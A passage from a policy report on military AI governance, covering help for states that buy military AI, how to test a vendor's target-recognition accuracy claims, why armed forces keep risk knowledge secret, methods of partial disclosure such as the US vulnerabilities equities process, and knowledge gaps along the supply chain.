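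However, keeping to safe subjects can mean meeting the wrong people. Hu Side, a former head of China's nuclear weapons institute, told Hecker in 2004 that only about 100 of its 20,000 employees worked on protecting nuclear material and related tasks. Most of the others worked on weapons, so a programme limited to safeguards gave the Americans little contact with them. Talks on AI that deal only with chatbots would have the same problem, because the officers who test armed drones would have no reason to attend.

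## Helping states that buy military AI

Most governments do not build military AI, so they have no safety methods to exchange with a rival. They will buy it from abroad and need to know whether a product does what its seller promises. Capacity building means giving another state the training, advice, tools or funds to judge and manage a technology itself.

Several other activities resemble capacity building. Arms assistance gives the recipient a weapon or the money for one. Sales support helps the recipient run a product it has already chosen, for instance when the manufacturer's engineers spend a week teaching soldiers to fly a new drone. In diplomatic dialogue, officials compare their views but may end up no better able to test anything. A useful test for capacity building is whether the recipient could now turn down a bad product without outside help. The manufacturer's course would probably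 fail this test, even if the soldiers learned a lot.

### What a buyer has to judge

UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, helped run five regional consultations on military AI in 2025. *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (Afina) reports that most of the states consulted expect to buy their systems abroad. *Capacity-Building as Risk-Reduction Infrastructure for Military AI* (Argüello, 2026) warns that a state buying abroad may think it is acquiring a capability when it is "importing dependency". The system may rely on a foreign company's updates, cloud servers and engineers for as long as it is in use.

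A state can also import AI without deliberately choosing to. Goussac and Boulanin (2026), in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, point out that AI is usually a component, so it may arrive as part of a new vehicle or in an upgrade to equipment the army already owns. A ministry that examines only products labelled "AI" will miss these systems. Argüello therefore wants states to keep an inventory of the models and sensitive data they use, as nuclear operators do for nuclear material.

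Before a purchase, the ministry has to judge whether it needs the system and whether the system suits the country's terrain and laws. While negotiating, it must work out which of the seller's claims it can check. After the purchase, it has to notice when an update makes the system worse, investigate accidents, and eventually retire the system, which includes deleting data and cancelling passwords. These tasks require lawyers, engineers, officers and contract specialists who understand one another. Goussac and Boulanin report that some militaries interested in AI are short of skilled workers, and that hype can hide what products do.

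### What is on offer

The help that reaches the most states is also the least detailed. In March 2025 the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) held two public webinars on military AI, including one on capacity building, and in July it held an in-person meeting. According to UNODA's *Key Takeaways of The Military AI, Peace & Security Dialogues 2025*, the webinars drew 205 and 187 people, about half of them from UN member states, and 33 delegates attended the meeting. South Korea paid for the series, and UNODA was still looking for money for the 2026 round. A webinar with about 100 officials can introduce many countries to the subject, but it can't teach them how to run a trial.

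The five regional consultations went further by having officials work through a fictional purchase and, everywhere except Geneva, a fictional accident. South Korea, Spain and the Netherlands organized the meetings with local hosts in Seoul, Geneva, Islamabad, Nairobi and New York. Each lasted one or two days.

UNIDIR also advises governments on writing national AI strategies. In 2024, its *Draft Guidelines for the Development of a National Strategy on AI* noted that only a handful of these strategies had a section on security and defence. The final version, *Guidelines for the Development of a National Strategy on AI* (Lopez Conte, October 2026), covers technical, legal and political considerations and is free for any government to use. A strategy can settle which ministry is responsible and how much it may spend, and without one a state may have nobody to send on a training course.

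In June 2026 UNIDIR brought this work together in a Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security in Geneva. UNIDIR's *A new home for AI governance* (2026) promises research, dialogue and practical help, including training, guidance and a lexicon of terms. The Centre is small for a global institution. UNIDIR lists a team of eight, including a research assistant and a fellow. If each spent a month a year advising one government, the team would reach eight countries a year and have time for little else besides research.

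The Centre added a forum in October 2026, open to governments, companies, researchers and campaign groups. ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) reports that UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, was vague about what the forum would do. A forum can put a procurement official in Nairobi in touch with someone in Seoul who has already bought the same system. Whether it does will depend on who attends, and buyers may speak less freely when sellers are present.

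Allies give each other much more intensive help. In 2020 the Pentagon started a partnership on military AI with 12 other countries, including Britain, Japan, Israel and Estonia. In an April 2023 trial involving more than 70 people, Australia, Britain and the United States flew drones together in southern England, retrained their recognition models during the flights and passed the models to one another. In a joint trial like this, engineers watch one another choose test cases and deal with surprises, so they pick up tacit knowledge that no guideline contains. But the most useful help has so far gone mainly to countries that were already good at military AI. The Pentagon's partnership, for example, had no founding members from Africa or Latin America.

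### What states have asked for

The submissions that the UN General Assembly received in 2025 mention growing technological gaps between states and excessive reliance on outside suppliers. But they are weak evidence of what the poorest buyers want, because about half of the 31 governments that replied in time were European and only one, Egypt, was African. The regional consultations reached many more of the poorest buyers.

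Participants in every region wanted to buy more carefully. They asked for training designed for buyers, an international guideline on what to expect from suppliers, and an exchange of good practice in weapons reviews. Some also wanted computing power, data centres and the technology itself, not only help in judging it. They suggested that courses train local trainers, that a neutral UN body coordinate the help, and that the UN develop an index showing what each country lacks.

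The regions differed in emphasis. African participants worried most about armed groups acquiring AI and about the shortage of local data for training or testing systems. Those from West Asia and the Middle East wanted a network of research centres to pass on knowledge. Latin American participants said their region had no established community of experts. Many armed forces there spend more time on disaster relief than on war, and several states objected to treating greater lethality as an opportunity. Participants in the Asia-Pacific consultation complained that the Pacific islands were underrepresented.

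In UNIDIR's hypothetical purchasing exercise, participants had two months to buy three systems during a growing conflict. For each system, each person chose three of ten possible safeguards. The table shows each safeguard's share of the votes for a decision-support system that would help commanders decide when to use force. Because each person had three votes, a safeguard that everybody chose would score 33%.

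| Safeguard | Africa | Asia-Pacific | Europe and North America | Latin America and the Caribbean | West Asia and the Middle East |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular legal reviews | 17% | 18% | 16% | 19% | 18% |
| Access to training data and test records | 17% | 15% | 3% | 15% | 13% |
| Disclosure of flaws found after the sale | 6% | 20% | 3% | 15% | 13% |
| Full control of maintenance | 15% | 4% | 3% | 0% | 15% |
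| Audits by an independent third party | 2% | 1% | 16% | 11% | 4% |

About half the participants in every region chose legal reviews. Participants in four of the five regions also cared a good deal about seeing the training data and test records, which a state needs to judge a system for itself. Few Europeans and North Americans voted for this, perhaps because many of them buy from companies they already know. They preferred to bring in an outside auditor.

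These figures are rough. Company staff, academics and campaigners voted alongside officials, and Afina warns against reading the results as regional positions. The Latin American percentages fit a total of 27 votes, which nine people would have cast, so one person changing their mind could move a figure by almost four points. The published percentages for Europe and North America add up to only 93%.

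Many participants in the exercise wanted the seller to hand over maintenance completely, but most of them said their countries lacked the people to do it. Full control is of little use to an army that cannot retrain the model. It may be sensible for a state in this position to demand the test records now and take over maintenance once it has trained some engineers.

### A target-recognition system for sale

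Suppose a mid-sized state wants software that marks military vehicles in its drone video so that its artillery can aim at them. A foreign company offers a system that it says is 97% accurate and wants the contract signed within two months.

The ministry should first find out what the figure means. Perhaps the system marks 97 of every 100 military vehicles and wrongly marks 3 of every 100 civilian ones. If the company tested it on equal numbers of each, 97% of the marks were correct. But on a road where only 10 vehicles in 1,000 are military, the same system would mark about 10 military vehicles and 30 civilian ones, so three out of four marks would be wrong. The ministry could easily misjudge what it is buying, even though the company reported its test result honestly.

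Goussac and Boulanin advise states to set explicit, testable requirements before they invite offers. This ministry might require that the system wrongly mark no more than 1 in 200 civilian vehicles in video from the ministry's own drones, including video shot at dusk and in rain. Even then, about a third of the vehicles marked on that road would be civilian, so the ministry should also require a person to check each mark.

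Argüello lists five questions that a state should be able to answer before it signs. One is whether the state can audit, test and explain the system. Good evidence would be the complete results of earlier trials, including failures, with a description of the places and vehicles involved, followed by a trial at home. A brochure or a demonstration at the company's own range is not enough. The ministry can run the home trial without the source code by filming 600 civilian vehicles on separate occasions, running the video through the system and counting the false marks. If there are none, the false-mark rate is probably below 0.5%, which meets the requirement. If the company refuses to release its records, the ministry can treat the 97% figure as unproven and run a larger trial of its own, or ask another customer how the system performed. If the company also refuses a home trial, the ministry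 should not buy the system for targeting.

Argüello also asks who controls updates and remote access. The contract should say who may change the system and when, but the ministry can check part of this itself by running the system for two weeks on a network with no outside connection. If it stops working, it depends on the company's servers. The ministry should also see a log of past updates and have the right to delay new ones until it has repeated its trial. In UNIDIR's exercise, fewer than 2% of votes in any region went to a backdoor that would let the supplier monitor the decision-support system for faults. This is understandable, since Pakistan had the same worry about American nuclear locks. But a seller that cannot see its product in use will find fewer faults to disclose. As a reasonable compromise, the army could open a connection when it wants help, watch what the engineers do,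 and then close the connection. If the company insists on permanent access, the state could use the system only for border surveillance, where a sudden shutdown or a bad update would do less harm.

The ministry buying the system also needs to know which foreign laws bind the provider. In 2019 the United States removed Turkey from the F-35 fighter programme for buying a Russian air-defence system, although Turkey was helping to build the aircraft and had already paid for some. The ministry should read the export licence, find out where the cloud servers are, and have its own lawyers list the foreign orders that could stop the service. Even if the company answers honestly, it cannot promise what its government will do. But the state can insist on a copy that runs on its own computers, and have a neutral third party hold the code and release it if the company stops supporting the product.

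Argüello asks who reports incidents, who investigates them and who can suspend the system. The best evidence is a rehearsal before signing, in which the ministry tells the company that the system has marked an ambulance as a target and times how long it takes to obtain the log and reach an engineer who can read it. Participants in the regional consultations were especially concerned about liability, because without clear terms a buyer in the Global South may have no effective way to pursue a foreign supplier. If the company won't accept liability, the state can hold back part of the price for two years, or require a bank guarantee that pays out when the system fails an agreed test.

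Finally, the state needs to know whether it could leave the seller without losing the ability to find targets. It can test this by loading its labelled video into a competitor's program, and by having its own soldiers run the system for a week with no company staff present. If the seller keeps the data in a format only its own software can read, leaving will be expensive, and a short lease is safer than a purchase. Whatever the contract says, the army should keep some people in practice at finding targets without the software.

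A mid-sized state may not have the bargaining power to win all of these terms. It would have more if several neighbours asked for the same terms, or if it had published its requirements in advance, as Goussac and Boulanin recommend, so that companies could design for them. If it is a party to Additional Protocol I, it can also tell the company that it must review a new weapon before adopting it and needs evidence to do so. This gives a company that wants the sale a reason to cooperate. If a war forces the state to sign anyway, it can use the questions it could not answer to decide where to put a human check.

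### Whether the help works

Afina reports encouraging signs that consultations and summits on military AI have influenced national policy, but the evidence is limited. African participants said that many of the continent's strategies covering military AI appeared in 2024 and 2025, and took this as evidence that the 2024 consultations had worked. Officials elsewhere said the summits on responsible military AI had influenced their weapons reviews and guidelines. However, governments everywhere were writing AI strategies in those years, and the officials were speaking at events organized by the summits' hosts. A new strategy also doesn't show that ministry staff have learned to recognize a misleading accuracy figure.

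In November 2026, UNIDIR (2026) announced an event on its Centre's first six months, to highlight progress, activities and ways to get involved. Six months is too soon to expect states to make better purchases, and a list of activities would not show whether purchases had improved.

Cyber security is a useful comparison because outsiders have been helping governments with it for much longer. Costa Rica adopted a national cyber security strategy in 2017 with help from the Organization of American States. In April 2022 criminals crippled its finance ministry's computers, and the president declared a national emergency. The attack shows that a government can adopt a strategy and still lack adequate defences, though the damage might have been worse without the strategy.

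Mine action has a better record, partly because its results are easy to check. Foreign organizations trained thousands of local people to clear mines, and inspectors can search a sample of the cleared land again to see whether anything was missed. Mozambique, once among the most heavily mined countries, declared itself free of known minefields in 2015. Help with buying military AI is harder to assess, because a ministry's decision to reject a bad recognition system has no such visible result.

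Trainers could measure what officials learn by building a recognizer with ten deliberate faults, such as a tendency to mark buses as troop carriers at dusk, and asking officials to find the faults before the course, just after it and a year later. If more countries apply than the course can take, the organizers could select participants by lot and give the others the same test while they wait. Without this comparison, they might credit the course with something officials had learned from the news. The test should also include a sound product, to check whether officials have merely learned to reject everything.

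Short courses might do harm. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people who knew a little about AI relied on it too much, while those who knew least were slightly averse to its advice. The experiment did not test training, but an official who has spent two days studying AI may well be easier to impress than one who recognizes his own ignorance and consults an engineer.

Staff turnover is a more ordinary problem. Officials in the consultations complained that the people responsible for military AI keep changing and take their knowledge with them. If a third of trained staff leave each year, fewer than a third remain after three years. Most of the benefit of a single workshop is then lost, which is a good reason to train local instructors who can repeat it.

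### Doctrine, dependence and markets

Critics suspect that donors use such help to spread their own ideas about war. Some participants in the consultations described the summits as Western-led and worried about double standards. The funding behind the 2024 draft guidelines gives the suspicion some support. UNIDIR, a UN institute, ran the programme that produced them, but the funding came from Microsoft and nine governments, which UNIDIR lists as eight European states and South Korea.

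The new Centre has a broader base of donors. According to ABC News, Geiss told reporters that the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France had all contributed. These five rivals are unlikely to agree on a doctrine to promote, but they all export weapons, so they may share a seller's view of how much a buyer is entitled to know. Advice on how many civilian deaths are acceptable also conveys a doctrine, so donors can leave that to each country's own lawyers and teach methods that are much the same in any army, such as how to count false marks.

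A stronger criticism is that help can make a state dependent on its advisers when it should make the state more independent. Contractors paid by the United States maintained much of the Afghan air force. When they left in 2021, the Afghans soon struggled to keep their aircraft flying, although Americans had trained them for years. A ministry that consults the same foreign adviser before every purchase is in a similar position. Donors can reduce this risk by agreeing at the start on a date after which the ministry runs its own trials and the adviser only comments on them. Without any help, a state will probably depend on the company selling the system instead.

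Training may also influence what a state buys. Officers who learn on one company's product will find its rivals awkward, and a government that pays for the course may hope to sell the equipment. Participants in the consultations suggested that future summits make room for demonstrations of products under development. The people who teach a ministry to test recognizers should not be selling one, although buyers need to see products and UNIDIR is drafting voluntary guidelines for the companies' behaviour. It would help to practise on a system that no one involved in the course wants to sell, or on one that the donor's army has rejected, if the donor is willing to explain why.

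Argüello proposes that states learn to evaluate and supervise military AI systems before anyone helps them obtain sensitive ones. This would address much of the concern about markets. Some governments, particularly those already fighting groups that use drones, will see it as a polite way of keeping them unarmed. Requiring these skills first is easier to defend if the help arrives quickly and the donor follows the same rule at home.

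The remaining objection is that workshops take the place of law. A government that opposes binding limits on military AI can pay for a few courses and say it is doing something about the risks. Small states also have few experts to spare. In the consultations, several said they had to choose which meetings to attend and would put the UN first. A week of training in 2027 might take a delegation's only engineer away from the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons.

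Training and limits can support each other, though. Argüello wants exercises in which officials work out which uses of military AI should be banned and what evidence would reveal a breach. An official who has watched a recognizer mark thirty civilian vehicles for every ten military ones will be able to make a specific proposal when negotiators discuss what a weapon must be able to distinguish.

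## Military secrecy and ways to share in spite of it

An official who has learned to test a recognizer will want to compare results with armies that already use it, and many of those armies will say their results are secret. Some have good reasons, but a reason for withholding raw trial images may not justify withholding a general warning, so it matters which reason a government has.

### Why armed forces keep risk knowledge secret

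The most familiar reason for secrecy is that an enemy who learns of a weakness, such as a recognition system's poor performance in snow, could exploit it. This reason no longer applies once the weakness is gone.

A report about a failure may also reveal what a system can do. In August 2019 President Trump posted a photograph of an Iranian launch pad after a rocket accident. Amateur trackers worked out which American spy satellite had probably taken it and estimated its camera's resolution. Coe and Vaynman (2019) note in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that voluntary reports may also allow unintended inferences about what a state has not disclosed. If an army publishes failure rates for desert, farmland and jungle, a reader may guess that it is not ready to fight in the Arctic.

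A rival might also copy a test method and use it to improve its own recognizer. Finally, a disclosure can expose the source of the information. If state A warns state B about a fault in B's missile-warning software, B will want to know how A found out. In September 1983 the United States played recordings of Soviet pilots at the UN to prove that the Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner. The recordings showed Moscow which Soviet radio traffic other countries could intercept, and Soviet forces reportedly changed their frequencies.

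Governments also keep secrets for poor reasons, such as avoiding embarrassment or liability. In 1948 an American B-29 bomber crashed while testing secret electronic equipment, killing nine people. When the widows of three civilian engineers sued, the Air Force refused to hand over its accident report, and in 1953 the Supreme Court accepted that military secrets might be at stake. When the report became public decades later, it contained nothing of substance about the secret equipment but described maintenance failures. An appeals court still held in 2005 that the Air Force could have reasonably feared revealing how the bomber worked, which shows that a bad motive is hard to prove even after the document is released.

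The table shows how far each of the four good reasons applies at each level of detail, from a general concept to a working system.

| Level | Exploiting a weakness | Inferring a capability | Copying a method | Exposing a source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General concept | Hardly | Hardly | No | Only if the state learned it by spying |
| Method | Slightly, because gaps in the tests may be gaps in the system | Somewhat, because the test conditions suggest where the state expects to fight | Yes | Rarely |
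| Test result | Strongly, until there is a fix | Yes, because a failure rate also gives the success rate | Little | If it concerns another state's system |
| Raw data | Strongly | Strongly, down to the camera's resolution | Yes, as training material | Often, because images can show where the camera was |
| Working system | Strongly | Strongly | Strongly | Possibly, through data left inside it |

Fear of embarrassment can motivate secrecy at any level, but it is most likely to do so with test results and accident reports. A superior can check for this motive by asking the official who wants secrecy what an enemy could do with the document that it could not do already. An official who has no specific answer probably has no good reason for secrecy.

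### When openness invites an attack

Coe and Vaynman explain why even a state with nothing to hide may refuse to open up. In their model, one state could arm itself and another wants assurance that it is not doing so. The first state can accept monitoring, for instance by admitting inspectors or reporting data. The chance that monitoring detects cheating must reach some minimum to deter it. But inspectors who count missiles at a base also learn how to attack it. If the chance of detection exceeds some maximum, the monitoring state would do better to use this knowledge, by attacking or building up its own forces, than to keep the agreement.

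A deal is possible only if the lowest level of openness that deters cheating (τ_min) is no higher than the highest level that doesn't make an attack attractive (τ_max). If deterring cheating takes a 60% chance of detection, but any chance above 40% requires revealing enough to make an attack attractive, no level of openness satisfies both sides. In the model, if monitoring revealed nothing else of military use, the two states could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, because they could make the monitoring good enough.

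Iraq is one of Coe and Vaynman's main cases. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it continued to obstruct the most intrusive inspections. They attribute this to a fear that the United States would use the access to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured other governments, which contributed to the war of 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections because they might reveal its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them. The great powers had most success in limiting large warships, which spies could count without anyone's cooperation.

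The argument concerns limits on weapons, so it does not apply to every exchange of risk knowledge. If a state warns others about how snow affects military AI, they can check the warning on their own equipment without having to trust that state's conduct. The problem arises when a rival needs assurance about the state's own systems, for example after the state promises that its drones cannot fire without a person's approval.

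Frequent updates make such a promise hard to verify. Coe and Vaynman expect monitoring to be most intrusive for capabilities that are small, quick to produce and similar to civilian products, and a drone's software is all three. An inspector's approval would cover only the version she examined, so she would have to return after every update, and each visit would teach her more about the drone's sensors, radio links and tactics. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, found a similar pattern across 24 military technologies. States have almost never agreed to control those that are both hard to distinguish from civilian versions and widely used across the armed forces and the economy. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" and place drones and cyber weapons in it.

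The same updates make it safer to publish old faults, which stop mattering once every drone has the new version.

States can reduce the problem by keeping the promised safeguard separate from the software that changes. For example, a switch that keeps the firing circuit disconnected until an operator closes it could stay the same through 50 updates, and an inspector could test it without reading the recognizer's code. If the safeguard has to be in the code, the inspector could check a digital fingerprint, which is a short number computed from the whole program. The fingerprint could show that a drone carries the approved version without revealing the code, but it would not verify drones that the inspector never sees.

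### What the law lets an official say

An American officer who knows how often a recognizer fails in snow may not be free to tell a foreign colleague. A 2009 executive order lets officials classify information as confidential, secret or top secret if its release could damage national security. The eligible subjects include weapon systems and the vulnerabilities of military equipment. The order forbids classifying information to conceal an error or prevent embarrassment, but the official who decides often works for the organization that made the error.

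The officer may give classified military information to a foreign government only with authorization. Under the national disclosure policy, the recipient must protect the information about as well as the United States does, and the United States must gain something at least as valuable as the information. The officer could therefore get permission to tell a British colleague the failure rate. The second condition could make it harder for a poor country with little to offer to receive such information, though officials can count a safer partner as a gain.

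Export controls restrict companies and universities more than officials, because government agencies can usually make official transfers without an export licence. American arms export rules cover technical data for designing, making, operating or repairing weapons. They exclude published information and the general engineering principles that universities teach, so anyone may explain why recognition systems fail in snow. But they cover "defense services", such as training a foreign army to use or repair a weapon, and a company needs approval for these even if its engineers rely entirely on published papers. American policy is to refuse approval for China, Russia and several other countries, while many transfers to Britain and Australia have needed no licence since 2024.

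The Commerce Department has a separate control list for products with both civilian and military uses. Universities may ask researchers to consult it before working with colleagues in a rival country. Bucknall and colleagues observe that few of these checks consider the specifics of a technology, so the checks do little to help a researcher decide whether a particular safety test is too sensitive to share.

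A 1999 American act also bars the Pentagon from exchanges with China's armed forces that would inappropriately expose them to advanced capabilities, including surveillance and joint combat operations, but it exempts search and rescue and humanitarian exercises. American and Chinese officers could therefore practise finding flood survivors in drone images together. The Americans could say that image-recognition systems often fail in snow, but not how often a particular American military system does.

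A Chinese officer faces similar limits. China's state-secrets law, revised in 2024, keeps three levels of secrets, which normally stay classified for up to 10, 20 or 30 years. Giving a state secret to a foreigner requires official approval. The revised law also protects "work secrets", information that is not a state secret but could have adverse effects if it leaked. This category is vague enough that a cautious officer will probably repeat only what his superiors have already published.

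The Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, coordinates the export controls of 42 states, including the United States and Russia but not China. It is not a treaty, and each member decides on its own licences. Its lists exempt technology in the public domain and basic scientific research. In 2013 the members added controls on software for breaking into computers, and security researchers complained that they might need a licence to report a flaw to a foreign manufacturer. The members responded in 2017 by exempting technology exchanged to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents. They could write a similar exemption for warnings about military AI, which would remove a legal obstacle for contractors but would not require anyone to disclose anything.

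### Ways to share part of what a state knows

A state can publish its test methods and keep the results secret. The US Army does this with many of its Test Operations Procedures, which describe how to test vehicles, weapons and other equipment. Readers learn how to run a trial but not which equipment failed. An ally that owns the faulty equipment therefore gets no warning, and outsiders can't tell whether the method finds real faults.

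Some methods are themselves sensitive. A realistic test of how well an AI model can carry out cyberattacks, for example, may amount to instructions for an attack. An executive order of June 2026 set up a classified process for measuring this ability, according to the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026). A workable compromise is to do as examination boards do, and publish the syllabus and the marking scheme but keep next year's questions secret.

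Removing identifying details protects the person or unit that reports a failure. Since 1976 NASA, the American space agency, has collected reports of mistakes and near misses from pilots and air traffic controllers. It removes these details before publishing the reports, and the aviation regulator waives penalties for many unintentional violations that people report promptly. This weakens a poor reason for secrecy, the fear of punishment. But readers cannot investigate a case themselves, and voluntary reports do not show how common a problem is. Removing names may also not be enough for military AI. If only one country flies a certain kind of drone in the Arctic, a report about "a drone in the Arctic" identifies the country. The editor would have to remove the climate as well, which may be the most useful fact.

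Withholding the details of a flaw until after it is fixed protects users while they are still vulnerable. Google Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has published the manufacturer, the product and the date of each report since a trial in 2025, but it can withhold the technical details for up to 30 days after a fix. In autumn 2026, for example, anyone could see that it had reported several flaws in Apple's image software on 25 August and that Apple had until 23 November to fix them, but not what the flaws were. The deadline keeps a manufacturer from putting off a fix indefinitely. Arghire (2026), in *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline*, reports that the deadline will fall from 90 days to 60 in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028.

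Armies would need more time, because they have to retrain a recognizer, repeat the trials and update every drone, including those they have sold. Project Zero's table records when a fix first protected a user's device, and an army should likewise wait to publish until the drones have the fix, not just until the engineers have finished it. Someone also has to decide who hears about a flaw first. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes an OpenAI plan for flaws that AI discovers, under which the people who maintain the software decide this. The military equivalent would be to tell the other users of the system before the public. Waiting for a fix delays publication, and a fault in cheap munitions that nobody intends to repair would stay secret indefinitely unless a deadline applied to it too.

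A trusted third party can compare secrets that their owners will not show each other. Satellite companies founded the Space Data Association in 2009 for this purpose. Each company gives the association precise data on its satellites' positions and planned movements, and the association warns the owners if two satellites may collide, so competitors do not have to see each other's data. Similarly, an institute in a neutral country could receive failure reports from two rival armies and tell both when they had found the same fault. But the states would lose control over what they submitted, and the institute would be an obvious target for spies.

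The third party therefore needs clear rules from the start. In July 2026 the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that collects reports of software flaws from government and industry. According to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026), the administration had not specified which agency would handle day-to-day operations or how it would protect sensitive data. A foreign military would be unlikely to submit anything without knowing who would handle its data and how it would be protected.

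States can also pool statistics without a third party by using secure multiparty computation. Suppose states A, B and C have each run 1,000 comparable trials, with 4, 0 and 7 failures. A splits its 4 into three random numbers that add up to 4, such as 52, −31 and −17. It keeps one and sends one to each of the others, and B and C do the same with their counts. Each state then adds up the three numbers it holds and announces the sum. The three sums add up to 11, the total number of failures, but no state has seen another's count. Employers in Boston have used this technique to calculate the pay gap between men and women without showing one another their payrolls.

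The pooled figure hides which state has the most dangerous system, so people near C's drones get no warning from it. It is also accurate only if each state enters its true count. If A and B compare notes, they can subtract their own failures and find C's 7, so small pools protect their members poorly. Even very large pools can reveal secrets. In January 2018 analysts noticed that a fitness company's map of its users' combined running routes showed the outlines of military bases, because hardly anyone outside the military was running there.

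### A rule for deciding what to disclose

Someone still has to decide whether to share at all and, if so, by which of these methods. *From Cyberspace to AI* (Lopez Conte, 2026) looks to cyber security for lessons on cooperation and accountability in military AI. The most relevant model for decisions about secrecy may be the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, through which the US government decides whether to report an unknown software flaw found by one of its agencies to the manufacturer or keep it for breaking into foreign computers.

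*Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) makes disclosing flaws the default, "absent a demonstrable overriding interest" in using them. A board decides whether to disclose a flaw. Its members come from about ten departments and agencies, including the Treasury, Commerce and State as well as the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA). The board weighs the flaw's value for intelligence and military operations against how many people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much damage it could do and whether users would install a repair. It also considers how companies and foreign partners would react if they learned that the government had known about the flaw. If members cannot agree, they vote, and an agency that loses can appeal.

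The White House described withholding a flaw as a temporary restriction, and the board reconsiders each decision to do so every year. Short of full disclosure, the board can tell users how to protect themselves without describing the flaw, tell allies about it in confidence, or limit how American agencies use it.

According to *Cyber (Dis)armament in Practice* (Benincasa, 2026), the main weakness of such arrangements is that states can keep flaws secret without having to answer publicly for the decision. In the United States, the NSA provides the board's secretariat although it is also one of the main users of the flaws.

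Benincasa also stresses that a secret flaw loses its value quickly once someone else finds it. In 2017, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied a collection of secret flaws and estimated that outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of them in a year. At that rate, a flaw has an 84% chance of staying secret for three years. If the rate rose to 30%, the chance would fall to 34%.

AI is probably raising the rate. By July 2026 Anthropic's Project Glasswing had found 6,202 apparently serious flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects, according to *Policy Pulse*, and about nine in ten of those that people had checked were real. *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that the United States and China both now have AI that finds flaws, so each is more likely to discover those the other is hiding. Daniel (2026), writing with Jason Healey in *After the Flood*, argues that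 the coming surge in discovered flaws requires changes to the American process, which Daniel oversaw as President Obama's cyber security coordinator.

The American policy is not an exact model for military AI, because it covers newly discovered flaws in information systems but leaves out weaknesses that result from poor configuration. If a recognizer fails in snow because nobody trained it on snow, that might not count as a flaw. A version for military AI should cover any failure that could kill people, whether or not a programmer made a mistake.

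### A flaw in both sides' air defences

Suppose two rivals, A and B, build their air-defence software on the same free program. The program combines radar readings into tracks and gives each track a label, such as "airliner" or "hostile". A's testers discover that when two aircraft pass close to each other, the program sometimes swaps their labels, so B's defences might fire at an airliner. A knows only through a spy that B uses the program.

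A's air force wants to keep the flaw in B's air defences secret. In a war, it could fly decoys close to its bombers, and B's missiles might chase the decoys. This would be lawful, though hiding a bomber behind an airliner would not be. Suppose the decoys would save the lives of 10 aircrew in a war, and the chance of war is 2% a year. Secrecy would then save an average of 0.2 lives a year, or fewer if B might find the flaw itself. If the flaw gives B's defences a 1 in 500 chance each year of shooting down an airliner with 200 people aboard, disclosure would save an average of up to 0.4 lives a year.

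If every life counts equally, A should disclose the flaw, even before considering that its own citizens might be on the plane or that the incident might start a war. If the chance of war rose to 20%, secrecy would save 2 lives a year and the same calculation would favour it, though the board could still warn airlines to avoid the area. Because nobody knows these probabilities precisely, A should disclose by default unless the air force can show that secrecy is worth more, which in peacetime it probably could not.

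A should first repair its own system within a fixed period, such as 30 days, and confidentially tell allies who use the program. It should then send the correction to the people who maintain the program, as any user might. B would receive the correction along with everyone else, without learning that A has a spy or that A's defences had the same fault. But B might not install the update for months, so the public notice should state the danger plainly and advise users to confirm an aircraft's identity by a second means before acting on a label. If A later learned that B had ignored the notice, it could again weigh a direct warning against the risk to its spy.

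The decision should belong to a board that includes the foreign and transport ministries and is chaired by someone from the head of government's office. The air force and the intelligence service should present their cases but have no veto. If the board missed its deadline, the decision would go to the head of government, who could keep the flaw secret only by signing an order with an expiry date.

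An independent inspector with full security clearance and engineers on staff should check the board's work and report to a committee of parliament. The inspector should compare the test units' own records with the board's files, because an agency can avoid the process by never submitting a flaw. The inspector should also read the reasons given for secrecy and look for cases where disclosure would hurt only the official responsible for the flaw. Each year the inspector could publish how many flaws the armed forces had found, how many they had disclosed and how long they had kept the rest secret. If they had found 40 and kept 35 secret, members of parliament could demand an explanation without knowing what the flaws were.

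## Commercial interest and who controls the evidence

Companies build most military AI, and they often keep the training data, early trial results and fault records to themselves. A state cannot share information it never received, and an inspector who reads every file in a defence ministry may still miss a fault that only the manufacturer knows about. Some ministries may find it convenient not to have this information, because a duty to warn like Albania's in the Corfu Channel case covers only what the state knows.

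### Who knows what along the supply chain

Typically, one company trains a general model and another, the integrator, combines it with sensors, maps and other software. An army uses the product, and a foreign army may buy it later. Privacy International's *When algorithms go to war*, written with the peace organization PAX, also lists the companies that supply the chips and networks, such as Nvidia and Cisco.

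| Party | What it learns at first hand | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training data, failed versions, known weak spots | What users ask of the model and what happens next |
| Integrator | How the model behaves with particular sensors, and complaints from several customers | How the developer trained the model |
| Military user | Real missions, operators' habits, some outcomes | Training data, and faults that other customers have found |
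| Foreign buyer | Its own trials and accidents | Nearly everything above, unless the contract provides it |

Some faults arise only when the work of two of these parties is combined. Suppose a developer knows that its vision model becomes unreliable on heavily compressed video. The integrator, unaware of this, compresses the video to fit a weak radio link. The army notices that the system marks too many tractors as artillery and blames its operators. Each party knows part of the explanation, but none has a reason to contact the others.

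Companies also make choices that determine how a system fails. *Collaboration without over-reliance* (Bruun and Goussac, 2026) mentions the decision threshold, the score at which software classifies something as a target. Suppose an integrator lowers the threshold because a customer complained about missed tanks. The system then finds 97 of every 100 military vehicles instead of 90, but wrongly marks 3 of every 100 civilian vehicles as targets instead of 1. If 10 of every 1,000 vehicles on a road are military, then for every 1,000 vehicles the system finds about one more military vehicle and wrongly marks about 20 more civilian ones. A buyer who hears only that the system finds more tanks will probably think it has improved.

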